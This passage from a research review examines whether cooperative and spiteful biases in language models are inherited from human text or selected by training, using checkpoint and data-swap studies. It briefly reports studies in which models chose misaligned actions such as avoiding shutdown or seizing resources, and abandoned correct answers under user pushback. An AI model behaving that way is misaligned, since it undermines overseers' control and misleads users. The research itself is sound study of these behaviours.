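*CoopShift*, the comparison of seven model families described earlier, is the most detailed study of this kind for cooperation. Liu and colleagues tested 21 checkpoints, three per family, on seven games with 84 payoff settings. Each family's last checkpoint came from either direct preference optimisation (four families) or reinforcement learning (three). In the 200-round games between copies of a checkpoint, the researchers prompted the players to aim for long-run points and told them there was a 99% chance of another round, so the players did not know when the game would end.

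The main result concerns the loss of cooperation that an earlier paper had found when models see more past rounds. This table shows how many percentage points cooperation changed when players could see forty past rounds instead of two, averaged over the six games with two possible moves:

| Family | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
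| OLMo-3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu 3 | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| **Average** | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

On average, supervised fine-tuning added 6.9 points to the decline and preference training added another 2.8, so about 70% of the extra decline appeared before preference training. These estimates are uncertain because they come from only seven families. The 95% interval for the first runs from about 0.2 to 13.7 points, and the interval for the second includes zero.

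OLMo-3 and SmolLM2 also strongly influence the average. In the other five families, supervised fine-tuning added 3.4 points on average and the later stage added 4.5. Nemotron-Cascade lost more at the later stage, and in InternLM2 the base model was most affected by a long history. Someone investigating a particular model therefore can't assume from the average that its bias appeared during supervised fine-tuning.

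Three checkpoints may be too few as well. Liu and colleagues followed Nemotron-Cascade through seven:

| Checkpoint | Cooperation with 40 past rounds visible | Change from 2 visible rounds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.5% | −6.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.8% | −10.6 |
| Reinforcement learning from human preferences | 38.7% | −19.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on following instructions | 55.9% | −11.7 |
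| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 57.5% | −11.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on programming | 55.5% | −7.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on software repair | 54.3% | −10.4 |

Cooperation fell by 16 points over two stages of training and recovered in the next, which rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its replies. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss this, because cooperation was almost the same at both. After the instruction stage, the model cooperated more but took less account of what cooperation was worth. In five of the games, cooperation had been 12.6 points lower with the least favourable payoffs than with the most favourable, and this gap shrank to 0.8 points.

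*Value Drifts* (2025) found a similar pattern to *CoopShift* in the values that models express. Supervised fine-tuning set those values, and widely used preference data hardly changed them because the preferred and rejected replies expressed similar values. When the researchers built pairs of replies that differed sharply in values, preference training could override what supervised fine-tuning had taught.

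*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a bias towards harmless options through the checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. The bias stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and jumped at direct preference optimisation. A sister model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same stages without acquiring it. The Instruct model's preference data compared replies to users, while the Think model's compared strong and weak reasoning. Identifying the stage therefore doesn't fully explain a bias, and the investigator also has to look at how the two responses in each pair differ. If both responses in every pair refuse the $20, those pairs do little to make the model refuse more often.

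Some biases grow at each stage of training after pretraining. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that total measured bias in Olmo-3-7B roughly doubled during supervised fine-tuning, to 35.8%, then rose to 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. One component, which the paper calls deep bias, stayed close to its level after pretraining.

### Whether the base models were cooperative or indifferent

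When forty past rounds were visible, the base models in *CoopShift* cooperated more on average than their descendants in all six two-move games. The public goods game shows why it may be wrong to conclude from this that pretraining produces cooperative models and that developers then make them less cooperative.

Each player in that game had one point to keep or contribute, in a group of three or five. A contributed point paid every player the same return, between 0.4 and 0.8 points, so contributing cost the player between 0.6 and 0.2 points. The table gives the average contribution rates with forty past rounds visible:

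| Return to each player | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 59.8% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43.2% | 38.6% | 35.4% | 33.7% |
| After preference or reward training | 42.2% | 38.7% | 35.6% | 31.4% |

Players earn less at the lower rates. In a group of three with a return of 0.8, each player earns 2.4 points a round if everybody contributes, about 1.84 on average at the base models' rate, and about 1.59 at the final checkpoints' rate. Self-interest does not justify the loss, because by the formula given earlier for repeated games, steady cooperation is worthwhile in a group of three even at the lowest return if the chance of another round is at least 75%, and here it was 99%.

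But the base models hardly reacted when contributing became three times as expensive. Their contributions fell by about 3 points across the range, compared with about 10 at each of the later stages. The results for single families, averaged over the four returns, explain why:

| Family | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% |
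| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| Tülu 3 | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| Zephyr | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| OLMo-3 | 10% | 7% | 13% |

Three base models contributed nearly every time at every return, and Zephyr's base model contributed about half the time. In the three families that started near 100%, later checkpoints contributed far less. In the other four, the last checkpoint contributed more than the base model, though only slightly more in OLMo-3. The average fall in this game therefore comes entirely from the three families whose base models may not have taken the payoffs into account.

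SmolLM2's results in other games strengthen that suspicion. Its base model chose the cooperative move at least 99% of the time in all five games where the players have the same two moves. In one of these games, a single volunteer is enough to give all three players a benefit. When volunteering costs 87.5% of that benefit, volunteering every time is a poor way to help anyone, because three volunteers leave the group with a total of 0.375 times the benefit, while one volunteer leaves it with 2.125 times.

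In the seventh game, the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim a sum. Both receive the lower amount, but the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays a penalty. High claims are cooperative, but SmolLM2's base model claimed only about 4% of the way up the range. A model with a cooperative disposition should have claimed more. A habit of picking options in a certain position or with a certain kind of label could produce both this result and the earlier one.

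An investigator can test whether a model is disposed to cooperate or is indifferent to the outcome by shuffling the order and names of the moves, then adding a version of the game in which the "cooperative" move leaves everyone worse off. A cooperative model should stop choosing that move once it does harm, while an indifferent one will keep choosing it. If a base model is indifferent, its cooperation rate should not be used as the baseline for a comparison.

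Indifference also complicates the result about long histories. A model that gives the same answer in every round cannot respond to its partners' defections, so SmolLM2's change from 0 to −16.1 points may mean only that fine-tuning made its answers depend on the game. OLMo-3 provides better evidence of a real change because its base model already responded to incentives in the volunteering game, where its cooperation fell from 83% to 30% as the cost rose. Yet a longer history reduced its cooperation only after supervised fine-tuning.

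In a game about overusing a shared resource, the last checkpoint showed less restraint than the base model in all seven model families, so the whole pattern is not an artefact of three unresponsive models.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Comparing stages cannot show whether supervised fine-tuning put a bias into a model or brought out one that was already there. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated these possibilities by cross-tuning. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan covers more than a thousand language tasks. They used three random seeds for each combination, which gave them twelve models.

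Each model then answered matched pairs of prompts for 32 cognitive biases. In the anchoring test, for example, both prompts asked what share of a budget to allocate, but one first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. The difference between the two answers gave a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score meant a bias in the usual human direction. The 32 scores formed a profile of each model.

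If the bias comes from the data, models with the same fine-tuning data should have similar profiles. If it comes from the base model, models with the same base should. Itzhak and colleagues compared the two groupings with several measures, including the silhouette score. For a model at average distance *a* from its own group and *b* from the other group, it is

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

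A score of 1 means perfectly separate groups, and 0 means that the grouping explains nothing. These are the results, with one score for each bias:

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping by base model did as well as letting an algorithm choose the two groups. Grouping by data did little better than chance, although a finer analysis of 6,000 separate scenarios found that the data also had a small, statistically significant effect. Six models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.096 for grouping by base model and 0.014 for grouping by data.

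The base model matters more than the data here, but both effects are small. Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, while models with the same data were about 4% closer to each other than to models with different data. Most of the variation between profiles was not explained by either the base or the data.

An investigator cares about one bias rather than a profile of 32, and single biases can behave very differently. The first rows below show a form of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The last rows show favouritism towards one's own group. Each figure is an average over three seeds:

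| Bias and fine-tuning data | OLMo | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, Tulu-2 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| Belief bias, Flan | −0.23 | 0.10 |
| Group favouritism, Tulu-2 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Group favouritism, Flan | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Belief bias clearly followed the base model. All six OLMo models scored below zero and all six T5 models scored above it, and changing the fine-tuning data made almost no difference. Itzhak and colleagues had picked these two base models partly because their original fine-tuned versions differed on this bias, which made such a split more likely to appear.

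Group favouritism did not vary consistently with either the model or the data. Training on Flan produced more of it than training on Tulu-2 in OLMo, but less in T5. Scores also varied widely between seeds. The three T5 models trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67, so someone who trained only one of them could have reported strong favouritism or none, depending on the seed.

The typical spread between seeds is 0.18, so the difference between two averages of three has a standard error of about 0.15. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take about 26 training runs for each combination. A run took five days on four graphics processors for OLMo and ten days for T5, so measuring a noisy bias precisely can take a lot of computing time.

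Few of the 32 biases concern cooperation, and group favouritism comes closest. The list also includes stereotyping and a self-serving bias, but the self-serving bias is taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure, not judging a fair settlement in one's own favour. The list omits the fixed-pie error, spite and vengefulness. The finding that biases follow the base model is therefore weak evidence that vengefulness does too, and a reason to test it.

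The design may also understate the influence of the instruction data. To save computation, the researchers trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The original Flan-T5, with full fine-tuning on far more data, scored 0.90 on group favouritism, well above the 0.19 average of the reduced versions. T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture, so a bias that depends on the base model need not come from its pretraining text. The experiment swapped only instruction data, so testing the raters' influence would require a similar swap of preference data.

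### When a bias appears and what it depends on

The 2025 result revised the same group's earlier conclusion. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their tuned versions on three biases, including the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a risky one that is worth more on average. The score for this effect rose from 0.03 in Mistral's base model to 0.29 in the tuned version, and from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5. In the GPT-3 series, it rose from 0.00 in the base model to 0.24 after instruction tuning and 0.67 in a version also trained on human feedback. Tuning therefore appeared to have introduced or amplified the bias, though the researchers left its ultimate origin open.

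Both results can be true. In the later paper, Itzhak and colleagues distinguish the latent bias a model acquires in pretraining from the bias observed in its answers. Fine-tuning may make a bias visible even though the base model determines what that bias is. A bias toward revenge that first appears after supervised fine-tuning could therefore come from the base model, and replacing the example replies might not remove it.

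Researchers who look inside models have found signs of latent biases. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied seven biases triggered by cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. Base models almost never followed the cues, but their internal activity contained a weak version of the pattern that drives the bias in tuned models. Tuning made this pattern three to five times stronger. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) likewise describes post-training as adjusting a mechanism that pretraining already created.

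### A pull towards cooperation inside a base model

The same kind of internal evidence exists for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but there the base model leaned towards cooperation. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, the source of the Circle-and-Square test, compared Llama-3-8B with its instruction-tuned version. The researchers took the model's internal state after each of its 32 layers, treated it as the final one, and calculated how probable "Cooperate" was compared with "Defect".

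In the base model, the probability of "Cooperate" had passed 60% by layer 13, came close to 99% at layers 27 and 28, and stayed high to the end. In the tuned model, the probability also rose late, reaching 95% at layer 30, but the last layer reduced it to 39%. In actual play, the tuned model cooperated only about 2% of the time. The researchers conclude that the tendency to cooperate came before instruction tuning, which restrained it. They suggest that the model learned it from human writing, which they consider mostly cooperative in tone, but present this as an untested interpretation.

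If they are right, human text can bias a model towards cooperation as well as against it. *CoopShift* is consistent with this. Llama-3.1-8B, the base model of its Tülu 3 family, contributed 98% of the time before fine-tuning and 38% afterwards.

Some details make the comparison less certain. The researchers tested the base model with an early set of prompts. With a later set, the tuned model's peak rose from about 80% to 95%, so the base model's figures could change too. The prompts also lacked the chat format that the tuned model was trained on, which may have favoured the base model. Most importantly, the tuned model's late surge disappeared when the moves had neutral names. The base model may have chosen "Cooperate" because of the word itself, without any tendency towards cooperative behaviour. Testing it with the neutral names would help settle this.

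### How comparisons of checkpoints go wrong

Base models continue text and often do not answer questions, so a test can miss a bias they have. *Instructed to Bias* scored the tuned models on the answers they wrote. The base models tended to reply with more questions, so the paper compared the probabilities they assigned to a fixed set of answers. One GPT-3 base model chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was.

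The prompt format can change which stage of training appears to have caused a bias. Mistral's base model scored 0.03 on the certainty effect when given only the question, but 0.31 when first given unrelated questions with answers in the same format. The tuned version scored 0.29 without examples. Comparing 0.03 with 0.29 suggests that tuning created the bias, while 0.31 suggests that the base model already had it. The other base models still scored low with examples, so the problem does not affect every model. Shapira and colleagues tested each model in its own format, plain text for base models and chat for tuned ones. It is sensible to run each test that way and then again with identical prompts.

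Self-play causes a different problem, because moving to the next checkpoint replaces both players at once. Suppose that a model cooperates with probability *p* after its partner has cooperated and with probability *q* after its partner has defected. Two copies that play each other for long enough settle at a cooperation rate of

rate = q / (1 − p + q)

With p = 0.95 and q = 0.20, the rate in self-play is 80%. If a stage of training lowers p to 0.90 and changes nothing else, that rate falls to 67%. Against a fixed partner that cooperates 80% of the time, the same model would go from 80% to 76%. Self-play is the right test for predicting how a group of copies will behave, but it is a poor measure of how much one stage changed the model because it amplifies the change.

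Liu and colleagues therefore also gave different checkpoints the same written records of past play and asked for a single decision. In the shared-resource game, some prompts described the round as the last and others gave a 99% chance of another round. The prospect of more rounds increased restraint by 6 points in the base models, 14 after supervised fine-tuning and 25 at the final checkpoint. In this game, later training made the models more responsive to a good reason to cooperate, even though they cooperated less in self-play.

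A second test used the public goods game, with the record of earlier rounds either shown or hidden. Showing the record reduced contributions even in the last round, by 16 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 12 after the later stage. Deterrence cannot explain this, because nobody could respond in a later round. The drop could be a sign of vengefulness, but a player also earns more by keeping the point in the last round, and hiding the record made the prompt shorter, so the result is only a reason to test further.

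Single decisions can mislead in the other direction. In one-off public goods games, the final checkpoints contributed 8.6 points more often than the models after supervised fine-tuning, but in repeated play they contributed 0.8 points less often. Someone who tested only one-off decisions would have credited preference training with an improvement that did not carry over to repeated play.

Two checkpoints can pass the same tests and still respond differently to later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) varied the last part of pretraining, then fine-tuned the models until they matched in instruction-following, refusal of harmful requests and general ability. Identical preference training then weakened their refusals by different amounts. If the same happens with vengefulness, a bias that seems to arise in preference training could depend on pretraining text.

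Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. Those in *CoopShift* have between 1.7 and 8 billion weights, and the larger of Itzhak's two main models has 11 billion. A larger model can give the opposite result. When the models played the named Prisoner's Dilemma without reasoning first, the tuned Llama-3-8B defected almost every time and the tuned Llama-3-70B always cooperated.

Released checkpoints also come from a single training run, so repeating the games does not show how much the results would differ after another training run. Liu and colleagues ran each repeated game five times, but the spread between the T5 models suggests that retraining could change the results far more than replaying the games.

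Finally, a checkpoint's name doesn't always show what went into it. The fine-tuned SmolLM2 model in *CoopShift* is listed as derived from a version with a longer context, but the base model in the comparison was the standard release, so some of the difference between them may not come from fine-tuning. A base model can also be influenced by the later training of earlier models. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* notes that the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. A bias that came from one model's raters could reach the next base model this way.

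Outsiders cannot carry out the procedure when developers withhold checkpoints or data. Itzhak and colleagues could not tell which instruction data Mistral's tuned model was trained on, or whether the GPT-3 versions differed only in their tuning. They tested GPT-4 without comparing it to a base model, because OpenAI had not released one.

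## Telling an inherited bias from a selected one

An investigator with every checkpoint may find that the seller's agent began refusing the $20 during reinforcement learning on bargaining games. Competition in those games could have produced the refusals, but the games could also have brought out a habit the base model already learned from human text. Knowing when the refusals began is therefore not enough to identify their source. To identify it, the investigator needs to create conditions in which an inherited bias and a selected bias would change differently.

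### Predictions that differ

Each row of this table describes one change or check, with the rest of the training kept the same:

| Change or check | Inherited bias | Selected bias |
|---|---|---|
| Train agents without any human data | Does not appear | Can still appear |
| Switch from absolute to relative scoring | Little change | Grows |
| Under relative scoring, compare each agent with more rivals | Little change | Shrinks |
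| Hide agents' preferences from their training partners | Little change | Shrinks, if spite worked as a commitment |
| Raise the share of biased examples in the human data | Grows | Little change |
| Filter the biased examples out | Fades | Little change |
| Look for human details that serve no payoff | Present | Absent |

By the earlier formulas, an agent that maximises its lead over its rivals' average should refuse offers below $50 out of $100 when training compares two agents, below $20 when it compares five, and below about $5 when it compares 21. If the agent instead copied its refusals from people, its threshold should stay roughly the same however many agents training compares.

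Hiding preferences is a narrower test because it removes only the advantage that spite gives as a commitment. If the bias survives, the investigator can rule out commitment as the cause, but not selection in general.

Human-like details that serve no purpose can be strong evidence that a bias was inherited. For example, *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) reports that several models produced more toxic text about 她们, the written form of "they" for a group of women, than about the default form. It is hard to think of a bargaining game that would reward this. Another example is the models that refused more low offers after experimenters induced sadness or disgust in them, because an unrelated mood does not change what an offer is worth.

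The absence of human details is weaker evidence, because a model can copy people badly. When people punish high contributors in a public goods game, they may be retaliating for earlier fines. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and what it dealt in the next was close to zero (−0.13 to +0.12). The option to punish also slightly reduced the agents' contributions, whereas it had raised people's final contributions by roughly 12 tokens. These agents had not learned the whole human pattern, but that does not mean they learned to punish through competition.

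### Why likeness to people proves little

Hammond and colleagues write that vengefulness could result from either competition or human data, so observing it in an AI agent isn't enough to identify the cause. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks human vengefulness likely evolved as a deterrent. If so, a training process with similar payoffs could make an AI agent vengeful for the same reason. That agent and one that had copied vengefulness from people would both refuse an unfair split from a buyer but accept the same split from a lottery.

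An agent that learned to retaliate in repeated games might also take revenge on strangers it will never meet again, as people do, so even its mistakes could match human ones.

A general resemblance to human vengefulness is much weaker evidence that a bias was inherited than a useless human detail is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator initially considers inheritance and selection equally likely. If an inherited bias would resemble ordinary human vengefulness 80% of the time and a selected one 70% of the time, the resemblance raises the probability of inheritance only from 50% to 53%. If a useless human detail would appear in 50% of inherited cases and 5% of selected ones, finding it raises the probability from 50% to 91%.

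Experiments on agents trained from scratch can show that selection is enough to produce a bias, but not that selection produced it in a particular language model, which could have learned the bias from human text. Similarly, if an experiment shows that human text alone can produce a bias, selection may still have contributed to the bias in that particular model.

If training records show that no stage scored the model against other agents or let partners respond to its dispositions, the bias cannot have been selected by competition during the model's own training. It could still have come from another model whose output this one learned from, or the developer could have chosen this model over other models because of how it bargained.

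### Crossing the data with the scoring

Nobody can train a language model without any human data and still have a model that writes human language. A practical experiment would instead remove the relevant part of the data and vary the scoring at the same time:

1. Pretrain base models on two versions of the same text. One version is complete. The other leaves out examples of people retaliating at their own expense, with other text in their place so that the total amount stays the same. Any later human examples and judgements need the same treatment.
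2. Train copies of every base model on the same bargaining games, half of them with absolute scoring and half with relative scoring.
3. Tell all the resulting agents to earn as much money as they can, and test them on new partners who cannot learn from a refusal. Subtract each agent's refusal rate when a lottery produces the split.

Suppose that the agents retaliate at these invented rates:

| | Absolute scoring | Relative scoring |
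|---|---|---|
| **Filtered human data** | 5% | 18% |
| **Unfiltered human data** | 20% | 45% |

Human data alone adds 15 percentage points to the 5% baseline, and relative scoring alone adds 13. If the two effects simply added up, agents with both would retaliate 33% of the time. They retaliate 45% of the time, so there is an interaction of 12 points:

interaction = 45 − 20 − 18 + 5 = 12

Relative scoring adds 25 percentage points to the retaliation rate when the human data is unfiltered, but only 13 when it is filtered. This interaction does not prove that human data makes a model more responsive to competition, because training often multiplies the odds of a behaviour, as preference training did in the earlier formula. With filtered data, relative scoring multiplies the odds of retaliation by about 4.2. Multiplying the odds by the same amount with unfiltered data would raise the rate from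 20% to 51%, more than the 45% observed. The combined effect is larger than expected when measured in percentage points but slightly smaller than expected when measured in odds, so the investigator should choose the scale before seeing the results.

The investigator also cannot divide the 45% neatly between the two sources. Filtering the data alone would lower the rate by 27 points, and switching to absolute scoring alone would lower it by 25. These reductions add up to 52 points, but the rate is only 40 points above the baseline. The experiment does show the effect of each change, which is usually more useful than knowing each source's share.

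Other invented results would lead to other conclusions:

| Filtered, absolute | Unfiltered, absolute | Filtered, relative | Unfiltered, relative | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% | The bias is inherited |
| 5% | 5% | 18% | 18% | The bias is selected |
| 5% | 20% | 18% | 33% | Both sources contribute, independently |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 30% | Competition strengthens a habit that only human data supplies |
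| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | The filter failed, or the bias has another source |

If the absolute-scoring agents' training partners can see or learn their preferences, spite could still spread as a commitment, and the investigator would mistake a selected bias for part of the baseline. The simplest solution is to hide preferences in all four conditions, then repeat the experiment with visible preferences. The filter also has to leave enough text about conflict for the models to learn the concept, because a model that can't recognize an unfair offer might accept one for that reason alone.

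Comparing four conditions also takes more data than comparing two. With 200 independent games in each condition, the 12-point interaction has a margin of error of almost 11 points. Differences between training runs add to that margin. If otherwise identical runs have a typical standard deviation of about 5 points, the margin with four runs per condition is still about 10 points, however many games each agent plays.

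### What happened when researchers changed the text

The closest evidence on group loyalty comes from *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had 77 language models write sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" and used a separate model to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Across the 56 models that could simply continue the two words, "We are" sentences had 93% higher odds of being positive, and "They are" sentences had 115% higher odds of being negative. In human writing from four collections of web text, the figures were 68% and 70%.

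Base models learn only to predict text, without competing for a score against other agents, so their bias is very probably inherited. Hu and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the text. They trained several families of older models further on posts by US Republicans and Democrats:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Higher odds that "We are" sentences are positive | 86% | 361% |
| Higher odds that "They are" sentences are negative | 83% | 550% |

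The researchers then repeated the training on a small GPT-2 model after removing some sentences from the posts. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us", half of the negative ones about "them", or half of both reduced the biases only slightly. Removing all of one kind reduced them further. When they removed all of both kinds, the biases fell to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it, and favouritism towards "us" almost disappeared.

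An inherited bias should rise with the share of biased examples, but these results show that it need not rise in proportion. An investigator who removed half of the examples and saw little change could have wrongly concluded that the data was not the source. Filtering was also unusually easy for Hu and colleagues, because they removed the same kind of sentence they later tested for. Text that could teach a model to retaliate in bargaining takes many forms, from a feud in a novel to a customer's complaint, and a filter would miss some of it. A model also gives up nothing by writing a hostile sentence about "them", so the study does not show that these models would give up money to harm an outsider.

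Models tuned on human preferences showed less of both biases than their base models. Someone who tested only the tuned models could have underestimated how much bias they had learned from the pretraining text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to the data half of the crossed experiment by pretraining models from scratch. They asked whether a model that reads about badly behaved AI systems will behave like them, and did not study retaliation. They used a blocklist to remove about 9% of the pretraining text, mainly discussion of AI, and replaced it with repeated text from the rest. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or seizing resources.

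The model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered text. On questions from a separate set of sources, the rates were 40% and 22%. Filtering therefore reduced the behaviour considerably but left much of it in place. Adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AI systems, equal to about 1% of the text, lowered the rates more, to 9% and 6%.

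Adding stories about misbehaving AI systems raised the base model's rate of misaligned actions from 45% to 51%. But after identical fine-tuning and preference training, that model chose fewer misaligned actions than the one without the extra stories. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. Because later training can reverse the effect of biased examples, an investigator should test for that effect in the base models as well as the finished ones.

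The margins of error in that study come from varying the wording of the questions, not from repeating the training runs. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100 processor. Training four base models on each version of the text would take about 160,000 hours before any bargaining training began.

The closest evidence on scoring comes from Piche and colleagues, whose models became greedy when reinforcement learning rewarded each agent for its own score. In one of their games, Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages and then propose how to divide coins worth 10 points each to one player and 1 to the other. On average, each player has the higher value half the time. They do best over many rounds if they are honest and always give the coins to whoever values them more.

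Agents rewarded only for their own scores were honest about their values but then asked for all the coins. They averaged 27.5 points a round with each other, while agents rewarded for the sum of both scores averaged 49.9, almost the maximum. All these agents began as the same Qwen model, so the difference came from the scoring, not from the human data. But the experiment did not include relative scoring, and the result was greed, not spite. The partner's score had a weight of 0 or 1, whereas relative scoring between two players would give it a weight of −1.

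### Tracing a bias to its training examples

Retraining a model for every suspected source takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to identify the responsible examples first. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this for OLMo 2, an open model that had begun to comply with some harmful requests after preference training. They recorded how the model's internal activity changed between its old and new answers to such requests. For each of 378,341 preference pairs, they also recorded how the activity differed between the rejected reply and the preferred one. A pair ranked highly if the two changes pointed in a similar direction, because training on it should then push the model towards the unwanted behaviour.

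They checked the ranking by retraining the model. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs reduced it by 78%. An investigator could use the same method on an agent that began refusing low offers after preference training. If the preferred reply was retaliatory in a few thousand pairs, and retraining without those pairs stopped the refusals, that would be good evidence of an inherited bias.

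Sometimes no such group of examples exists. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. In OLMo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, although the researchers found no examples of this behaviour in the data. In much of the data, a large model had written the preferred reply and a small model the rejected one. The large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one.

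The method that had worked for Xiao and Aranguri failed here, as removing as many as 60,000 pairs did not reduce the behaviour. But the rate was 0.6% instead of 35% when Blank and colleagues trained only on the pairs from those two models and reversed every label, making the small model's replies the preferred ones. The signal was apparently spread thinly over the whole dataset. This kind of training rewards whatever distinguishes the two models, including patterns that can't be seen in any single reply.

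An inherited bias may survive filtering of the data, so its persistence is not evidence that training selected it. If models wrote the replies, the investigator should test those models for the bias, then retrain with replies from different writers or with the labels reversed. Vengefulness may not spread the way sycophancy does, but it could pass unnoticed through pairs of replies about cooking or programming.

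Tracing is harder still in reinforcement learning, where the training examples are the model's own attempts. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a harmless habit in a small model by rewarding it for answering one nonsense word with another, then used several standard methods to look for the attempts that had taught the habit. The methods seemed to do far better than chance, but so did a control that ranked training steps only by the size of their effect on the model, without any information about the habit. Once Nautiyal controlled for how fluent each attempt was, the results for individual attempts changed from one training run to the next.

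Retraining gave a clearer answer. In a closely matched version of the setup, leaving out the attempts that had earned the bonus reduced the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while leaving out the same number of random attempts had no effect. Retraining with different rewards is therefore a better test for a suspected selected bias than ranking past games. Even if the rewarded games made the refusals spread, human text may have led the model to try refusing in the first place.

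### Mixed cases

Most language models that compete will already have learned from people, so selection acts on tendencies that came from human data. If competition multiplies the odds of retaliation by 4.2, as in the invented experiment, a model that starts with a 0.1% chance of retaliating reaches only about 0.4%, while one that starts at 20% reaches 51%. In a case like this, the human data largely determines whether there is a habit for competition to strengthen, and the bias is partly inherited and partly selected.

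A model that competes for an audience can also pick up human preferences from it. El and Zou trained models to win over simulated readers, then showed real people 925 pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama model and one by the untrained version. People preferred the trained model's description 56.2% of the time, so the model had evidently learned something about human taste as well as how to win the competition.

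Two changes would separate the effect of competition from that of the readers' taste. The researchers could have readers rate each message on its own, then train on the highly rated ones. If the harmful content still increased, head-to-head competition would not be necessary for the increase. They could also keep the contest but replace the readers with an automatic check of factual accuracy. If the harmful content stopped increasing, the readers' taste would be the likely cause.

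Selection can also act after training, without changing any model. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users chose a model and a general attitude for their agent, and less successful users copied more successful ones. Suppose one model refuses fair deals 5% of the time and another 40%. If the second model's share of users rises from 10% to 60%, the average refusal rate rises from 8.5% to 26%. Each model could have inherited its bias from people, and selection could have made the more biased one more common.

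Populations of language models can also drift without selection, which may explain some of the changes that Vallinder and Hughes saw in their donor game. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition to measure this drift, and does not tell the agents the market's rules, so the agents cannot plan for those rules. If refusals rose by 15 percentage points with selection and by 10 without it, selection would account for 5 of the 15 points.

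When a model learns from another model's output, it may inherit a bias that did not come from humans. The model that wrote the data might have become spiteful through competition. The investigator then has to work out whether that model's bias was inherited or selected, and perhaps do the same for the model that taught it. Filtering out human examples would not help if the bias came from machine-written ones.

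Finally, an agent can acquire a bias by generalising badly, for example by carrying a habit of retaliation from repeated games into single rounds. This can happen without biased human examples or relative scoring. To test for it, an investigator can train two matched groups of agents with the same human data and absolute scoring, one on repeated games and the other on single rounds, and then test both on single rounds. If only the agents trained on repeated games retaliate, they have probably carried over a habit that helped them in those games. Training an agent not to retaliate in single rounds would be a poor test, because it could suppress the behaviour whatever its source.

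## Choosing a remedy that fits the source

If relative scoring taught the seller's agent to refuse the $20, correcting the raters' judgements will do little, because the next round of bargaining games will teach it to refuse again. If the agent copied its refusals from people, relative scoring didn't cause them, so removing it doesn't address the source. Switching to absolute scoring can still weaken the habit, because it counts a refused $20 as a loss, but only if low offers come up in training.

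### Changing the competition

For a bias that came from selection, the Center on Long-Term Risk recommends choosing models by their absolute performance. Changing the scoring formula takes almost no effort. If a developer can keep only one agent and must rank the candidates, it can have each one play the same set of outside partners, so that no candidate can lower another's score.

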